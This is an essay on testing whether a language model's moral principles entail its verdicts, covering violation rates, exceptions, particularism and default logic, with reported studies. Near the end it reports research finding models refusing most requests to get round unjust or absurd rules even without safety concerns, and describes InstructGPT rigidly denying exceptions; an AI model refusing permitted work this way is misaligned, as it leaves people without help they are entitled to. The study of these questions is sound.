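# Do a language model's moral principles imply its verdicts? Tests of entailment and joint consistency

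## What the test asks: principles, verdicts and the facts that connect them

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. People ask chat systems built on these models moral questions, such as whether to report a friend, which patient should get the last kidney, or whether eating meat is all right, and the systems readily answer. It is hard to judge how good the answers are, because most moral questions worth asking a model have no answer that everybody would accept. Scoring a model against answers written by one group of annotators mostly measures its agreement with that group. *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024), a study of how consistently models answer reworded moral questions, gives this lack of agreed answers as its reason for measuring consistency.

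Checking a model's answers against each other does not require an answer key. If a model calls an act wrong in one reply and permissible in another, at least one reply is mistaken. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) make the same point about chess evaluations, forecasts and bail decisions, where a contradiction proves that there is an error but does not show which answer is wrong. They assume that a true answer exists even when nobody knows it, which some philosophers deny for morals. Even if those philosophers are right, contradictions are a practical problem, because nobody can follow advice that the same purchase is both wrong and permissible.

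Philosophers have long run this kind of check on human readers. In *The Commonsense Case for Ethical Vegetarianism*, Engel (2016) starts from moral principles he thinks everyone already accepts and argues that, to be consistent with them, readers must conclude that eating meat is wrong. A tester can do the same with a language model by asking which principles it accepts and what it thinks of particular cases, then checking whether its answers are consistent with each other.

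### Why a clash takes three statements

Take these three statements:

- Causing suffering that serves no need is wrong.
- Buying factory-farmed meat causes such suffering.
- Buying factory-farmed meat is permissible.

The statement about suffering in general is a *principle*, a moral statement about all actions or situations of some kind. The statement that the purchase is permissible is a *verdict*, a moral judgement on one described case (wrong, permissible or required). A *bridging premise* is the non-moral or classifying statement that brings the case under the principle.

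Premises *entail* a conclusion when the conclusion must be true if all the premises are. Statements are *jointly satisfiable*, or consistent, when they can all be true together. Premises therefore entail a conclusion exactly when the premises and the conclusion's denial are not jointly satisfiable, so a program or person that can check one property can check the other.

A little notation makes the example easy to inspect. Let S(x) mean "x causes suffering that serves no need", let W(x) mean "x is wrong", and let m be the act of buying factory-farmed meat. "Permissible" means "not wrong". The three statements are then:

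- for every x, if S(x) then W(x);
- S(m);
- not W(m).

The principle applies to every x, so it implies that if S(m), then W(m). Together with S(m), it therefore implies W(m). The verdict is that W(m) is false, so the principle, S(m) and the verdict cannot all be true.

Dropping any one of the three claims removes the conflict. Someone who accepts the principle and the permissive verdict can reject the bridging premise and believe that factory farming causes no needless suffering. That belief may be false, even absurdly so, but it is consistent with the other two claims. Someone who accepts the bridging premise and the verdict can reject the principle. A consistent vegetarian can accept the principle and the bridging premise and reject the verdict.

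A principle usually implies nothing about buying meat without a bridging premise, a factual claim that connects the principle to the case. A clash between a principle and a verdict therefore usually involves at least three statements. The exception is a principle about every act, such as "nothing is ever wrong", which needs only the fact that buying meat is an act. A tester who asks a model for its principles and verdicts but supplies the facts is measuring the model's disagreement with the tester's own view of farming. To avoid this, either the model must accept the bridging premise itself or the description of the case must stipulate it.

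Bridging premises also tend to combine facts with value judgements. While objecting to the philosopher Michael Huemer's treatment of animal ethics, the economist Bryan Caplan set out the usual argument in numbered steps on Econlib: suffering is bad; it is wrong to cause an enormous amount of something bad for relatively minor benefits to ourselves; factory farming does just that. How much a caged hen suffers is a factual question for people who study hens. Whether the pleasure and convenience of cheap eggs are "relatively minor" benefits is a comparison of values, which a reader can dispute while accepting all the facts about farms. "Serves no need" involves the same sort of judgement. A good test has separate questions for the factual claim and the value judgement, so that a model's rejection of the premise can be traced to one or the other.

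### The forms of the test

The simplest form of the test moves from the premises to the verdict. The tester asks whether the model accepts the principle, then whether it accepts the bridging premise, and finally whether the purchase is permissible. The model fails if it accepts both premises but judges the purchase permissible.

The test can also start from the rejected verdict and work backward. To be consistent, a model that will not call the purchase wrong has to either deny that the purchase causes needless suffering or give up the principle. The same three statements conflict in either direction, but reversing the order adds a good deal to the test because the tester asks different questions. A program that continues text may well handle "so is it wrong?" better than "then which of your two premises do you withdraw?".

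Another form uses no case, only a principle and its negation. The negation of "causing suffering that serves no need is always wrong" is "causing suffering that serves no need is sometimes permissible", and a model that accepts both has contradicted itself. "It is never wrong" is a stronger claim than the negation. A model can consistently reject both "always wrong" and "never wrong", because it may think that such acts are wrong in some cases and permissible in others. A tester who treats "never wrong" as the negation will record contradictions that are not there.

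The last form compares two cases that differ only in ways the principle doesn't mention. The principle about suffering doesn't mention species or products. So if a model agrees that buying factory-farmed pork and buying factory-farmed chicken both cause suffering that serves no need, it must give both the same verdict to be consistent.

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 1,003 short first-person remarks about using animals, such as "My new boots are made from genuine buffalo hide", and asked whether each was morally wrong or acceptable. On average, the models called remarks about fur wrong 49% of the time and remarks about meat 28% of the time. The figure was 69% for rabbits and 27% for sheep. Such differences can be consistent with a single principle. Somebody may hold that food answers a need and a fur coat does not, or that sheep on the whole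 have better lives than caged rabbits. The bridging premises then differ, and the verdicts don't contradict each other. To show a contradiction, the tester has to ask about suffering and need for each case separately.

Paired cases have a further limit, because the principle that whatever causes needless suffering is wrong gives only a sufficient condition for wrongness. If neither of two acts causes needless suffering, a model can consistently condemn one of them for another reason, such as that the meat was stolen. The two verdicts would have to match only if the principle were that an act is wrong *if and only if* it causes needless suffering.

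### Implied, contradicted or left open

In natural language inference, a standard task in computational linguistics, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) bases its consistency measure on this task, and the same three categories suit moral answers. Together, the principle about suffering and the bridging premise about factory farming entail "buying factory-farmed meat is wrong" and contradict "buying it is permissible." They leave open whether it is wrong to buy meat from an animal that lived well and died without pain.

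People underrate how many verdicts a principle leaves open. The inference from "the principle does not condemn this purchase" to "the principle permits this purchase" is easy to make but invalid. A model may call the painless meat wrong or permissible without contradicting anything it accepted before. A test that scores either answer as a failure relies on a principle the tester has added.

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models in 19 configurations on scenarios in which two patients need the same kidney and one has a history of heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet. In one set of scenarios, the models rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on a five-point scale, almost the same as the human average of 4.42. In another set, the models had to allocate the kidney and chose to do so at random in 82.6% of trials,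 whereas 67.6% of the human participants gave it to the patient without the history.

The claim that the patient is responsible for her drinking doesn't entail that she should lose the kidney. That step needs a principle that responsibility for an illness lowers a patient's claim to treatment. The models seem to reject this principle, since they rated allocation by past behaviour as unfair at 5.61 on a seven-point scale, against 3.90 for the human participants. They can consistently hold that she is responsible, that it would be unfair to decide on that basis, and that lots should be drawn. Hosseini and colleagues read this pattern as a stable moral commitment. The models disagree with the human participants, but their answers would pass a joint-consistency test.

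### Why agreement on cases never proves a principle

Entailment runs from principle and fact to verdict. It does not run the other way, however many verdicts a tester collects.

Suppose a model condemns all of a thousand described acts of needless cruelty. Its verdicts fit the principle that causing needless suffering is wrong. If all the cases happen to involve dogs and cats, the verdicts fit equally well the principle that causing needless suffering *to animals that people commonly keep as pets* is wrong. They also fit the principle that whatever most of one's neighbours would condemn is wrong. Each new case can eliminate some rival principles, but others always remain, because no list of verdicts covers every act that a principle covers. A single verdict can, however, contradict the first principle, as when the model calls a purchase permissible while granting that it causes needless suffering.

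This asymmetry limits what studies can show when they infer a model's principles from its answers. Bonagiri and colleagues had a language model read each question and its answer, then write the "rule of thumb" behind the answer, a short general judgement about right and wrong behaviour. They measured how similar these rules were across rewordings of the same question. This is a reasonable way to compare answers, but it cannot show that the answering model accepts the rule, since many different rules would have produced the same answer. A test of entailment has to obtain the principle by asking the model about it.

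### Getting an answer that one can test

Logic applies to statements, but a model produces text that varies from one run to the next. The tester therefore has to decide which statements to count as the model's answers before checking them.

A test can ask all its questions in one conversation or in separate sessions. Within a conversation, the model's earlier replies are part of the text it continues, so it can fit a new answer to an old one. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a question-answering model of that time. The model answered yes when asked whether a swallow has gills, but no when the question came with its own earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. In separate sessions the model can't see its earlier answers, so any fit between them has to come from its settled tendencies.

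When Hosseini and colleagues ran their kidney scenarios in two formats, random allocation fell from 83% in one long conversation to 64% when each question came in a fresh prompt. They conclude that the conversational format neither created nor inflated their main patterns. It didn't create them, but a 19-point drop looks a lot like inflation, and a contradiction rate computed from these answers would differ between the formats. The two formats test different things, so neither is the correct one. A single conversation tests whether a model's answers stay consistent when the earlier ones are in its context, as a user would want in a long discussion. With separate sessions, the test is whether two users who ask different halves of the question get compatible advice.

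Chance can also make a model look inconsistent. Most systems draw each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, put 2,939 everyday quarrels from an internet forum to four models, the newest of them from early 2025, and repeated each question three times. The models' verdicts varied between repetitions on 4–13% of the quarrels. The same noise affects tests of entailment. If a model's usual answers are fully consistent but its verdict flips at random one time in ten, and each question is asked once in a separate session, the model will appear to violate 10% of the rules whose premises it accepts. Repeating the questions and taking the majority answer removes most of this noise. However, Hosseini and colleagues point out that ten nearly identical replies from one model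 are not ten independent observations, so counting them that way would overstate the evidence.

A model's verdict can change with the wording of the question. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure for handling this that is still a sensible default. For each of 1,367 scenarios with two possible actions, Scherrer and colleagues wrote the question in six forms, using three templates with the two actions in either order. They sampled several replies to each form, sorted the replies by the action favoured, and averaged the shares over the six forms with equal weight. This estimates how often the model favours an action when the form of the question is chosen at random. The equal weights are the analyst's choice, as Scherrer and colleagues note, and other weights can give different results. They also note that a model can be confident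 under each wording but inconsistent across wordings. Averaging makes such a model look undecided, and it might be more honest to record that it has no answer to the question independent of the wording.

Some rewordings change verdicts far more than others. In the forum quarrels, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that small edits (a dropped sentence, a changed detail of the weather) altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the noise. Retelling the same quarrel from another point of view altered 24.3%. Agreement was 67.6% among versions of the task that all demanded a fixed verdict label and differed only in how they arranged the instructions. In tests of principles against cases, testers tend to phrase principles impersonally and cases in the first person ("I bought…"), so part of an apparent conflict between principle and verdict may be an effect of the voice. Testers can easily ask for all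 three statements in the same voice and answer format.

A test of entailment needs a standard for when a model endorses a statement. Kassner and colleagues suggest that a system believes something if it gives the same answer to different phrasings of the question and also answers correctly about what the statement implies. This is an attractive everyday account of belief, but a test of entailment can use only the first condition. If believing a principle required accepting its implications, no model could believe a principle and violate it. A workable standard is that the model says yes in a clear majority of samples under every wording, with the threshold fixed before the results are in. On a rating scale, the tester also has to choose which ratings count as a yes. Hosseini and colleagues, for example, report an average of 3.37 out of five on whether the patient is responsible for being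 *denied* the kidney, which is a yes if the cutoff is 3 but not if it is 4.

The three statements must also use the same terms. A principle about fault implies an answer about responsibility only with a further premise that links the two. In the same study, the models were less willing to say that the patient was "at fault" than that she was "responsible", and this gap was much larger than among the human participants.

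Refusals and "it depends" answers are the most troublesome. Tests often forbid them, which forces the model to choose between two options. To study the effect of forbidding them, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models which of two abstract values they put first (truthfulness or privacy, for instance). They then compared the resulting ranking of 16 values with the ranking implied by the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models could also answer "equal" or "depends" about the abstract values, they did so in 48% to 100% of comparisons. Leaving those answers out made the two rankings agree much better. For one large Llama model, the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the models could abstain in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many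 of them, because too few definite choices remained. The same models can therefore look coherent or incoherent depending on which answers the tester permits.

Smaller details of the permission matter too. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports that several older open models refused to rate the offensiveness of a text far more often when the prompt did not insist on an answer; one Llama 2 model refused 74% of the time under that prompt. In the kidney experiment, five models took the third option in 79% of trials when its label was "decide randomly" and in 59% when it was "decline to choose". Only the first option is a verdict about what to do with the kidney, namely to draw lots for it.

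A tester should score "it depends" according to the question it answers. If the question was about a principle, the model has not accepted the general statement, and the test should not treat it as accepted. The model may accept a version with exceptions, which needs a different logic. If the question was about a case, the description may have left out something relevant, such as whether the buyer had anything else to eat, and the tester should describe the case more fully. A model that accepts the bridging premise and accepts the principle without reservation, but still answers "it depends" about a fully described purchase, has failed to draw a conclusion that its premises commit it to. This is not a contradiction, so the score sheet should have a separate column for it.

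### The violation rate

With answers in hand, the tester can count. Each rule has the form "if these premises, then this conclusion", for example "if the principle about suffering and the bridging premise about farming, then buying factory-farmed meat is wrong". The *violation rate* is the share of rules whose conclusion the model does not accept, among the rules whose premises it does accept:

violation rate = (rules with premises accepted and conclusion not accepted) ÷ (rules with premises accepted)

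The measure comes from Li and colleagues, who call it the conditional violation. Kassner and colleagues restated it as this simple count and reported 1 minus the rate as "consistency".

Suppose a tester writes ten rules. The model rejects a premise in two of them, so the tester excludes those two. Of the remaining eight, the model accepts the conclusion in six, calls the act permissible in one, and answers "it depends" in one. The last two are violations, so the violation rate is 2 ÷ 8, or 25%. Only the "permissible" answer is an outright contradiction, so the contradiction rate is 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5%.

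Dividing by eight instead of ten matters because, in logic, an "if… then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a model that accepts no principles satisfies every rule. Li and colleagues also define a global violation, which divides by everything in the test set, and they warn that a model can lower it just by not satisfying the premises. For example, a second model might accept the premises of only two of the ten rules and fail one of them. Its global violation would be 10%, against 20% for the first model, so it would look more coherent even though its violation rate is 50%. That 50% is also very uncertain because it is based on only two applicable rules, so a report of the violation rate should always include the number of applicable rules.

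Measured rates of inconsistency differ just as widely depending on which cases are counted. Li and colleagues tested whether programs from 2019 followed the simple rule that if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. One program broke the rule on 18% of all sentence pairs and on 60% of the pairs where the rule applied.

Violation rate and stability under rewording are separate measures, and a model can do well on either without doing well on the other. A model is stable if it gives the same answer when a question is reworded, which Bonagiri and colleagues tested with five paraphrases for each of 10,000 questions. A model that answered yes to the principle, yes to the bridging premise and "permissible" to the purchase, under every paraphrase and on every run, would be completely stable but have a 100% violation rate on that rule.

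The remarks about animals come close to a real instance. Jotautaitė and colleagues asked models whether each remark was speciesist, meaning that it discriminates by species, and whether it was morally wrong. The models' answers varied very little between runs. On average, they classified 86% of the remarks as speciesist and judged 34% wrong. They therefore classified at least 52% of the remarks as speciesist without judging them wrong, even if every remark they judged wrong was among those they classified as speciesist. If a model with these average answers also accepted the principle "whatever is speciesist is wrong", its violation rate would be at least 52 ÷ 86, or about 60%. The researchers did not ask the models about that principle, so the results do not establish a contradiction. A model could consistently give all these answers if it used "speciesist" as a purely descriptive word,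 or held that discrimination by species is wrong only in some circumstances.

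## Principles that allow exceptions

Almost everyone who says that lying is wrong allows exceptions. They would excuse a lie to a man who is hunting for his wife with a knife, and would still say that lying is wrong. A language model that learned from what such people write is likely to answer as they do. If a tester translates "lying is wrong" as "for every x, if x is a lie, then x is wrong", then excusing the lie contradicts the translation, but the model never accepted that every lie is wrong.

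According to Väyrynen's *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, most people grow up with principles against stealing and hurting others, recognise that these need refining to handle exceptions such as self-defence, and assume that the correct principles are close to the ones they learned. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could finish refining them. If so, strict entailment remains the right test and only needs better principles; otherwise, the test needs a different logic or a different target.

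### Reasons that count without settling the verdict

The best-known account of principles with exceptions comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he imagines that he has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and could prevent a serious accident by not turning up. He thinks he should break the promise, and nearly everyone would agree. Kant, as Ross presents him, holds that relieving distress never justifies violating duties such as keeping promises and telling the truth. G. E. Moore holds that there is only one duty, to produce as much good as possible, so a promise matters only through its consequences.

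Ross finds both views too simple. Suppose keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. Few people think the extra unit creates a duty to break the promise. The promise must therefore carry some weight of its own, though less than preventing a serious accident does.

Ross called an act with this kind of weight behind it a *prima facie duty*. He apologised for the phrase because it suggests a first impression that may be an illusion. Many philosophers now prefer *pro tanto*, "to that extent". A *pro tanto principle* states a reason for or against an act, but other reasons can outweigh it. Ross's list covers keeping promises, making amends, gratitude, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not injuring people. He compared these duties to forces in physics. Gravity always pulls a body in a certain direction,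 but where the body goes depends on all the forces acting on it.

Let L(x) mean "x is a lie" and R(x) mean "there is a moral reason against x". Read as a pro tanto principle, "lying is wrong" means that for every x, if L(x) then R(x). This principle has no exceptions. Together with the fact that a particular act m is a lie, it entails R(m). It does not entail that m is wrong overall, and Ross thought that no further principle could make that conclusion follow. On his view, even someone who knew exactly how far an act would help some people and harm others could not deduce the overall verdict, just as a reader cannot deduce a poem's overall beauty from a list of its good and bad qualities.

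A model that accepts the pro tanto principle can therefore excuse a lie without contradicting itself. It would contradict itself if it denied that the lie counted against the act at all, and a tester can ask about that directly. Ross also observes that people who rightly break a promise in order to relieve someone's distress still feel some compunction and recognise a duty to make it up to the person they let down. If a model answers that this person is owed nothing, not even an explanation, it may be treating the promise as void rather than outweighed.

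Some overall verdicts still follow from principles on this view. Hooker (1999) defends general principles in *Moral Particularism* and points out that, for a follower of Ross, an act that violates no pro tanto duty is permissible. So a model fails a test of strict entailment if it accepts this principle and says that an act violates no such duty, but then calls the act wrong.

### Dancy's case against principles

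The philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks that Ross kept too much. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he argues that even pro tanto principles are dispensable. The argument runs:

1. A feature that counts against one act may count in favour of another, or make no difference to it.
2. So no true principle fixes what a feature contributes wherever it occurs.
3. So sound moral judgement does not depend on principles.

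Dancy's considered position is slightly weaker than the second step. He accepts that some features may happen to count the same way in every case, but denies that moral thought depends on this.

He calls the first step the *holism of reasons* and supports it with examples from outside ethics. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. Similarly, the fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but may count in favour of it for someone protesting against a law that intrudes on private life. He also gives odder, moral examples, such as someone who promises not to keep their next three promises, or someone who wipes the sweat from a torturer's brow, where being considerate does not make the act any better.

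Hooker thinks a defender of principles can deal with such examples in two ways. One is to insist that the feature still counts but something else outweighs it. On this view, stealing a stranger's change to phone for an ambulance is right, but the theft still counts against it. The other is to state the principle more carefully. For promises, Hooker proposes that keeping a morally permissible promise always counts in favour of an act, provided that nobody obtained the promise by coercion or deception. He also doubts the comparison with belief. A full statement of the reason for believing that something is red might include the belief that conditions are normal, in which case the reason always supports believing it is red. And an outweighed reason to act leaves something behind, such as a duty to apologise, whereas an outweighed reason to believe may leave nothing.

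Dancy answers that the added clauses are *enabling conditions*, not reasons. The absence of coercion doesn't itself favour keeping a promise, but it allows the promise to do so. Adding enough of these conditions guarantees that there is a reason among the promise and its conditions. Dancy sees no need for such a guarantee. He may be right about how reasons work, but a guarantee is all that a test of entailment needs. If "uncoerced, undeceived and permissible" ensures that a promise gives a reason to keep it, a model that accepts the refined principle has to accept what follows from it, even if the clauses aren't themselves reasons.

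Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, raises a different objection: Dancy's examples concern reasons that rest on deeper ones, and the deeper ones seem less likely to change from case to case. Crisp suggests that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. This is close to the principle about needless suffering, and it is hard to think of an act that is better *because* an animal suffers.

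The most damaging objection is to the step from holism to the absence of principles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever point out that a feature's contribution can change from case to case according to a rule. Kant arguably held that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act when its pursuit is compatible with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. This view is holist, but it is also a principle. Dancy replied that any principles compatible with holism would be "cosmic accidents", patterns that nothing explains. Ridge and McKeever answer that this depends on what moral properties are. If being good *is* being a pleasure without malice, then the rule that malicious pleasures don't count is no accident. I find it hard to see how holism alone could rule this out, so Dancy's reply seems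 to need a separate argument that no such explanation exists.

The last step concerns how people learn to make moral judgements. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that people learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases, which would be impossible if wrong acts shared no pattern that a learner could pick up. Dancy compares moral competence to knowing the word "and", which competent speakers understand in "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher" without a core meaning that covers every use. Ridge and McKeever argue that reliable judgement in unfamiliar cases requires a finite set of features that can be reasons and a finite set of conditions that determine when they are. Their critics reply that even wise people may fail when a case is strange enough.

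Part of the test still applies under particularism. Dancy accepts that moral beliefs, like other beliefs, must be capable of being true together, but he rejects the demand that a feature count the same way in every case. If particularism were true and a model knew it, the model would accept few principles, so the tester would have few applicable rules on which to compute a violation rate. The model's verdicts and its claims about the facts could still be inconsistent with each other.

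### Conclusions that a new fact withdraws

In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added. A new premise can rule out some of the situations in which all the earlier premises are true, but it can't add any, so the conclusion holds in those that remain. In everyday moral reasoning, however, people draw *defeasible inferences*, which hold by default but which they can withdraw when they learn more about the case.

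In *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), the philosopher John Horty builds a theory of reasons on *default logic*, a formal account of such inferences. A default is a rule of the form "if A, then normally B". The reasoner starts with some facts, a set of defaults and a priority ordering among them. The facts trigger a default when they establish its "if" part, which then serves as a reason for the conclusion. In a simple case, the reasoner draws that conclusion unless the facts also trigger a higher-priority default that supports an incompatible one.

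Suppose Maya has promised to meet a friend for lunch. The defaults are:

- D1: if Maya promised to be at lunch, she should go to lunch;
- D2: if someone near her is badly hurt and she can help, she should stay and help.

D2 has priority over D1, and Maya can't both go to lunch and stay to help. At first, the only other fact is her promise. D1 applies and nothing opposes it, so the conclusion is that she should go to lunch. If we add the fact that a cyclist is badly hurt in front of her and she can help, D2 also applies and defeats D1, so the conclusion is that she should stay. She still made the promise, and it is still a reason to go, but the conclusion that she should go no longer follows.

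Default logic can also exclude a default altogether, which philosophers call undercutting. If Maya had made the promise only because somebody threatened her, a further default could exclude D1. This would represent the promise as void rather than outweighed, so she would have no reason to go to lunch even on a day without accidents.

If D1 and D2 were strict rules, the promise would imply that Maya should go to lunch and the accident would imply that she should stay, and these conclusions are incompatible. A tester could repair D1 by writing "if Maya promised *and nobody nearby needs her help*, she should go". But then the promise alone would not imply that she should go. The tester would first have to establish that nobody nearby needs her help and that no other exception applies. A default allows the conclusion without checking every exception.

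Horty applies this logic to Dancy's argument. Whether a promise is a reason depends on the context, as holism requires, but a fixed set of defaults and priorities determines the answer in each case. Holism is therefore compatible with principles. The logic cannot show that real morality has such a set, and a particularist will still deny that it does.

Default logic is useful to a tester only if the model supplies a priority between D1 and D2. Without one, the reasoner can accept either conclusion, so neither verdict counts as a mistake.

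### Too strict or too loose

A tester checking a model's verdicts against "lying is wrong" must decide how strictly to read the principle. If it allows no exceptions, every lie the model excuses counts as a contradiction, including the lie to the man with the knife. The violation rate then mostly measures how often the model sensibly excuses lies in emergencies, and the most rigid model gets the best score.

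The obvious way to allow exceptions is to read "lying is wrong" as "other things equal, lying is wrong". This reading fits what people mean, but no verdict can contradict it unless someone specifies which other things matter. Suppose a model accepts the principle and then excuses all fifty lies in a test. After each verdict, it can explain that other things were not equal because the truth would have hurt, the liar was tired or the matter was small. A model that condemned all fifty lies would be equally consistent with the principle.

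Ridge and McKeever's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey describes two proposals that make the hedge more specific. Richard Holton reads the principle as "if an act is a lie, *and that's it*, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other moral principle overrides this one, given the facts. Mark Lance and Margaret Little read it as a claim about privileged or normal conditions. Their version also covers cases where the principle has lost its point, such as a game in which deceiving other players is part of the fun.

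Holton's version suits a test particularly well because it puts the hedge into a premise that the model can accept or reject. The tester describes a lie and asks whether anything else about the case overrides the principle against lying. If the model says no, the principle and the facts strictly entail that the lie is wrong. The tester should ask this in a separate session, before asking for the verdict. Otherwise the model can produce an overriding consideration to suit a verdict it has already given.

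### Making the model commit itself first

The other remedies also get commitments from the model before it is given the test cases. The simplest is to ask for a complete list of exceptions. Suppose a model says that lying is wrong except to prevent serious harm, in games, and where the other person has agreed to it. If the model also confirms that the list is complete, the principle becomes "every lie outside these exceptions is wrong", and ordinary entailment applies. The model then contradicts its principle if it approves of a man telling his sister that he loves the scarf she knitted when he hates it.

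A model may well answer that no list of exceptions could be complete, a respectable position close to Dancy's. The tester can then record only that the model didn't commit to a complete principle, not that it violated one. Vague exceptions cause more trouble. "Serious harm" can be read to include a sister's disappointment, and "unless there is a good enough reason" leaves the verdict open again. Before asking about lying, the tester can ask whether the sister's disappointment would be a serious harm and use the answer as a bridging premise. The case description must also rule out each listed exception, since not mentioning the sister's prior consent doesn't establish that she gave none.

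Asking for priorities is harder, because few people have priorities that a program could use. Hooker describes a full ranking: never do A; never do B unless it is necessary to avoid A; never do C unless it is necessary to avoid A or B; and so on. Such a ranking would settle every conflict between kinds of duty, but followers of Ross deny that any correct one exists. Ross himself held that keeping a promise *normally* comes before helping others, and that helping comes first only when the promise is fairly trivial and the good at stake is very great. A model asked whether promises outrank helping people should probably say that it depends. The models that Mahajan and colleagues tested often gave such answers about abstract values when the option was available.

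A better question specifies how much is at stake on each side. If the model's verdict is that Maya should miss lunch to help a cyclist with a broken arm, its verdict should be the same for a cyclist with two broken arms, other details unchanged. This check requires the model to agree that a worse injury is a stronger reason to help, but not to rank duties. It leaves the judgement Ross describes, about when one duty outweighs another, entirely to the model.

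A model's verdict sometimes depends on an exception missing from its stated principles. The case of the man and his sister may be an example, since the model's explanation for permitting the lie is that it spared her feelings over something unimportant. It would be harsh to count this as a plain failure, because hardly anyone can list all their exceptions in advance. The tester can instead write new cases with the same feature, such as a lie about a dull dinner party or a friend's terrible poem, and check whether the model applies the exception there too. If it condemns the lie about the poem, it has to identify some difference between the cases.

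This is a fair demand on particularists as well. Dancy suggests that a particularist might ask for the same judgement in two similar cases unless one can give a reason for judging them differently. A defender of principles may want that reason stated as a principle. Neither demand stops someone determined to make excuses, because any two cases differ in some way. Dancy discusses this worry as special pleading. The tester therefore has to use each new reason to build further cases, and stop after a number of rounds fixed in advance.

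The score should show how often the model needed new exceptions to justify its verdicts. Suppose a model judges 40 cases of lying, and 30 of its verdicts fit its original list of exceptions. The other ten rely on new exceptions, six of which the model applies consistently to parallel cases and four of which it drops. A violation rate of 25% would wrongly count the six consistent exceptions as contradictions, while a rate of 10% alone would hide that a quarter of the verdicts depended on exceptions the model had not mentioned. An evaluation should therefore report both figures. If nearly every verdict needs a new exception, the original principle explains almost none of them, even if the model applies each exception consistently.

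### What experiments on exceptions have found

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022), the best-known experiment on exceptions, tested models that are now several generations old. Its dataset, MoralExceptQA, contains 148 short cases about rules against cutting in line, interfering with someone else's property, and "cannonballing" into the pool at an imaginary summer camp. The researchers invented the camp rule, so it could not have appeared in any model's training text. For each case, the model had to predict whether most people would allow the rule to be broken.

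The cases vary in small, controlled ways. Of the people asked, 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order without waiting, but only 5% would let a traveller skip the line three hours before a flight. Most people would excuse a child who jumps into a pool to escape a bee. In the property cases, a stranger asks a man named Hank to damage his neighbour's property. The damage ranges from painting a mailbox blue to demolishing the house, and the stranger either offers Hank between $100 and $1 million or threatens to kill his son.

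InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, matched the human majority on 64% of the cases, compared with 61% for a program that always answered "no". Of InstructGPT's mistakes, 98.5% were failures to allow an exception, though some older models allowed almost everything. When Jin and colleagues asked for explanations, InstructGPT quoted the literal rule in 79% of cases and left out the new circumstances. It upheld a ban on cannonballing, meant to protect an art class, even on a day when there was no art class.

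Jin and colleagues then had the model work through a series of questions about the purpose of the rule and who would gain or lose before it gave a verdict. This raised its F1 score, which penalises neglect of either answer, from 54 to 64 out of 100. Simple agreement rose only from 64% to 66%. The prompt was a modest improvement that mainly made the mistakes less one-sided.

Rigid verdicts of this sort differ from people's, but they are not inconsistent. The program that always answers "no" would pass a strict test of entailment on all 148 cases, because it never allows anything that the rules forbid. Jin and colleagues did not ask the models which exceptions they accepted, so their results cannot show whether the verdicts fitted the models' own principles. The same cases would suit a test of this well. A tester could ask a current model for the exceptions to "no cutting in line", then present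 the 66 queue cases, which offer parallels across a deli, a bathroom, an airport and a classroom.

Such parallel cases need varied wording, since a model may treat two cases alike because they share an exception or merely because they share most of their words. In the bathroom cases, the similarity of InstructGPT's answers correlated with the similarity of the texts at 0.90, compared with 0.19 over the whole set.

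Later work has looked more at the reasons models give. *MoReBench* (2025) scores the reasoning in models' replies against more than 23,000 human-written criteria for 1,000 scenarios, and finds shortcomings in the leading models of the time. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) disputes such pessimism, reporting that even some smaller models do well on four abilities involved in moral reasoning when researchers elicit the reasoning better. *MoReBench* could show whether a model notices that a promise was trivial or a threat was real, but it doesn't test whether a reply fits the model's own principles, because its criteria reflect what human annotators wanted to see. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that prompts modelled on the steps of human reasoning narrow the gap in flexibility between models and people, much as Jin and colleagues found.

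Models may still be rigid about what they are willing to do. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) asked models for help getting round rules that did not deserve compliance, because the authority behind them was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or absurd, or the case was a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of 14,650 such requests, even when a request raised no separate safety concern. In 57.5% of cases they engaged with the reason the rule lacked force but still declined to help. The paper concludes that models refuse independently of their ability to reason about rules. That is plausible, but a model can refuse to help with an act without judging it wrong. It can consistently hold that a tenant may break an absurd rule and that it should not help strangers break rules when it can't check their stories. To find a contradiction, a tester would have to ask the model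 separately whether the tenant's act is permissible, whether helping is permissible, and which principle connects the two.

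## Sets of moral answers that cannot all be true

Testers compute the violation rate by checking one rule at a time. A model can pass every rule on the tester's list and still contradict itself, because a contradiction may involve several principles and verdicts that no single rule on the list combines. The tester has to check whether all the answers can be true together to find such a contradiction.

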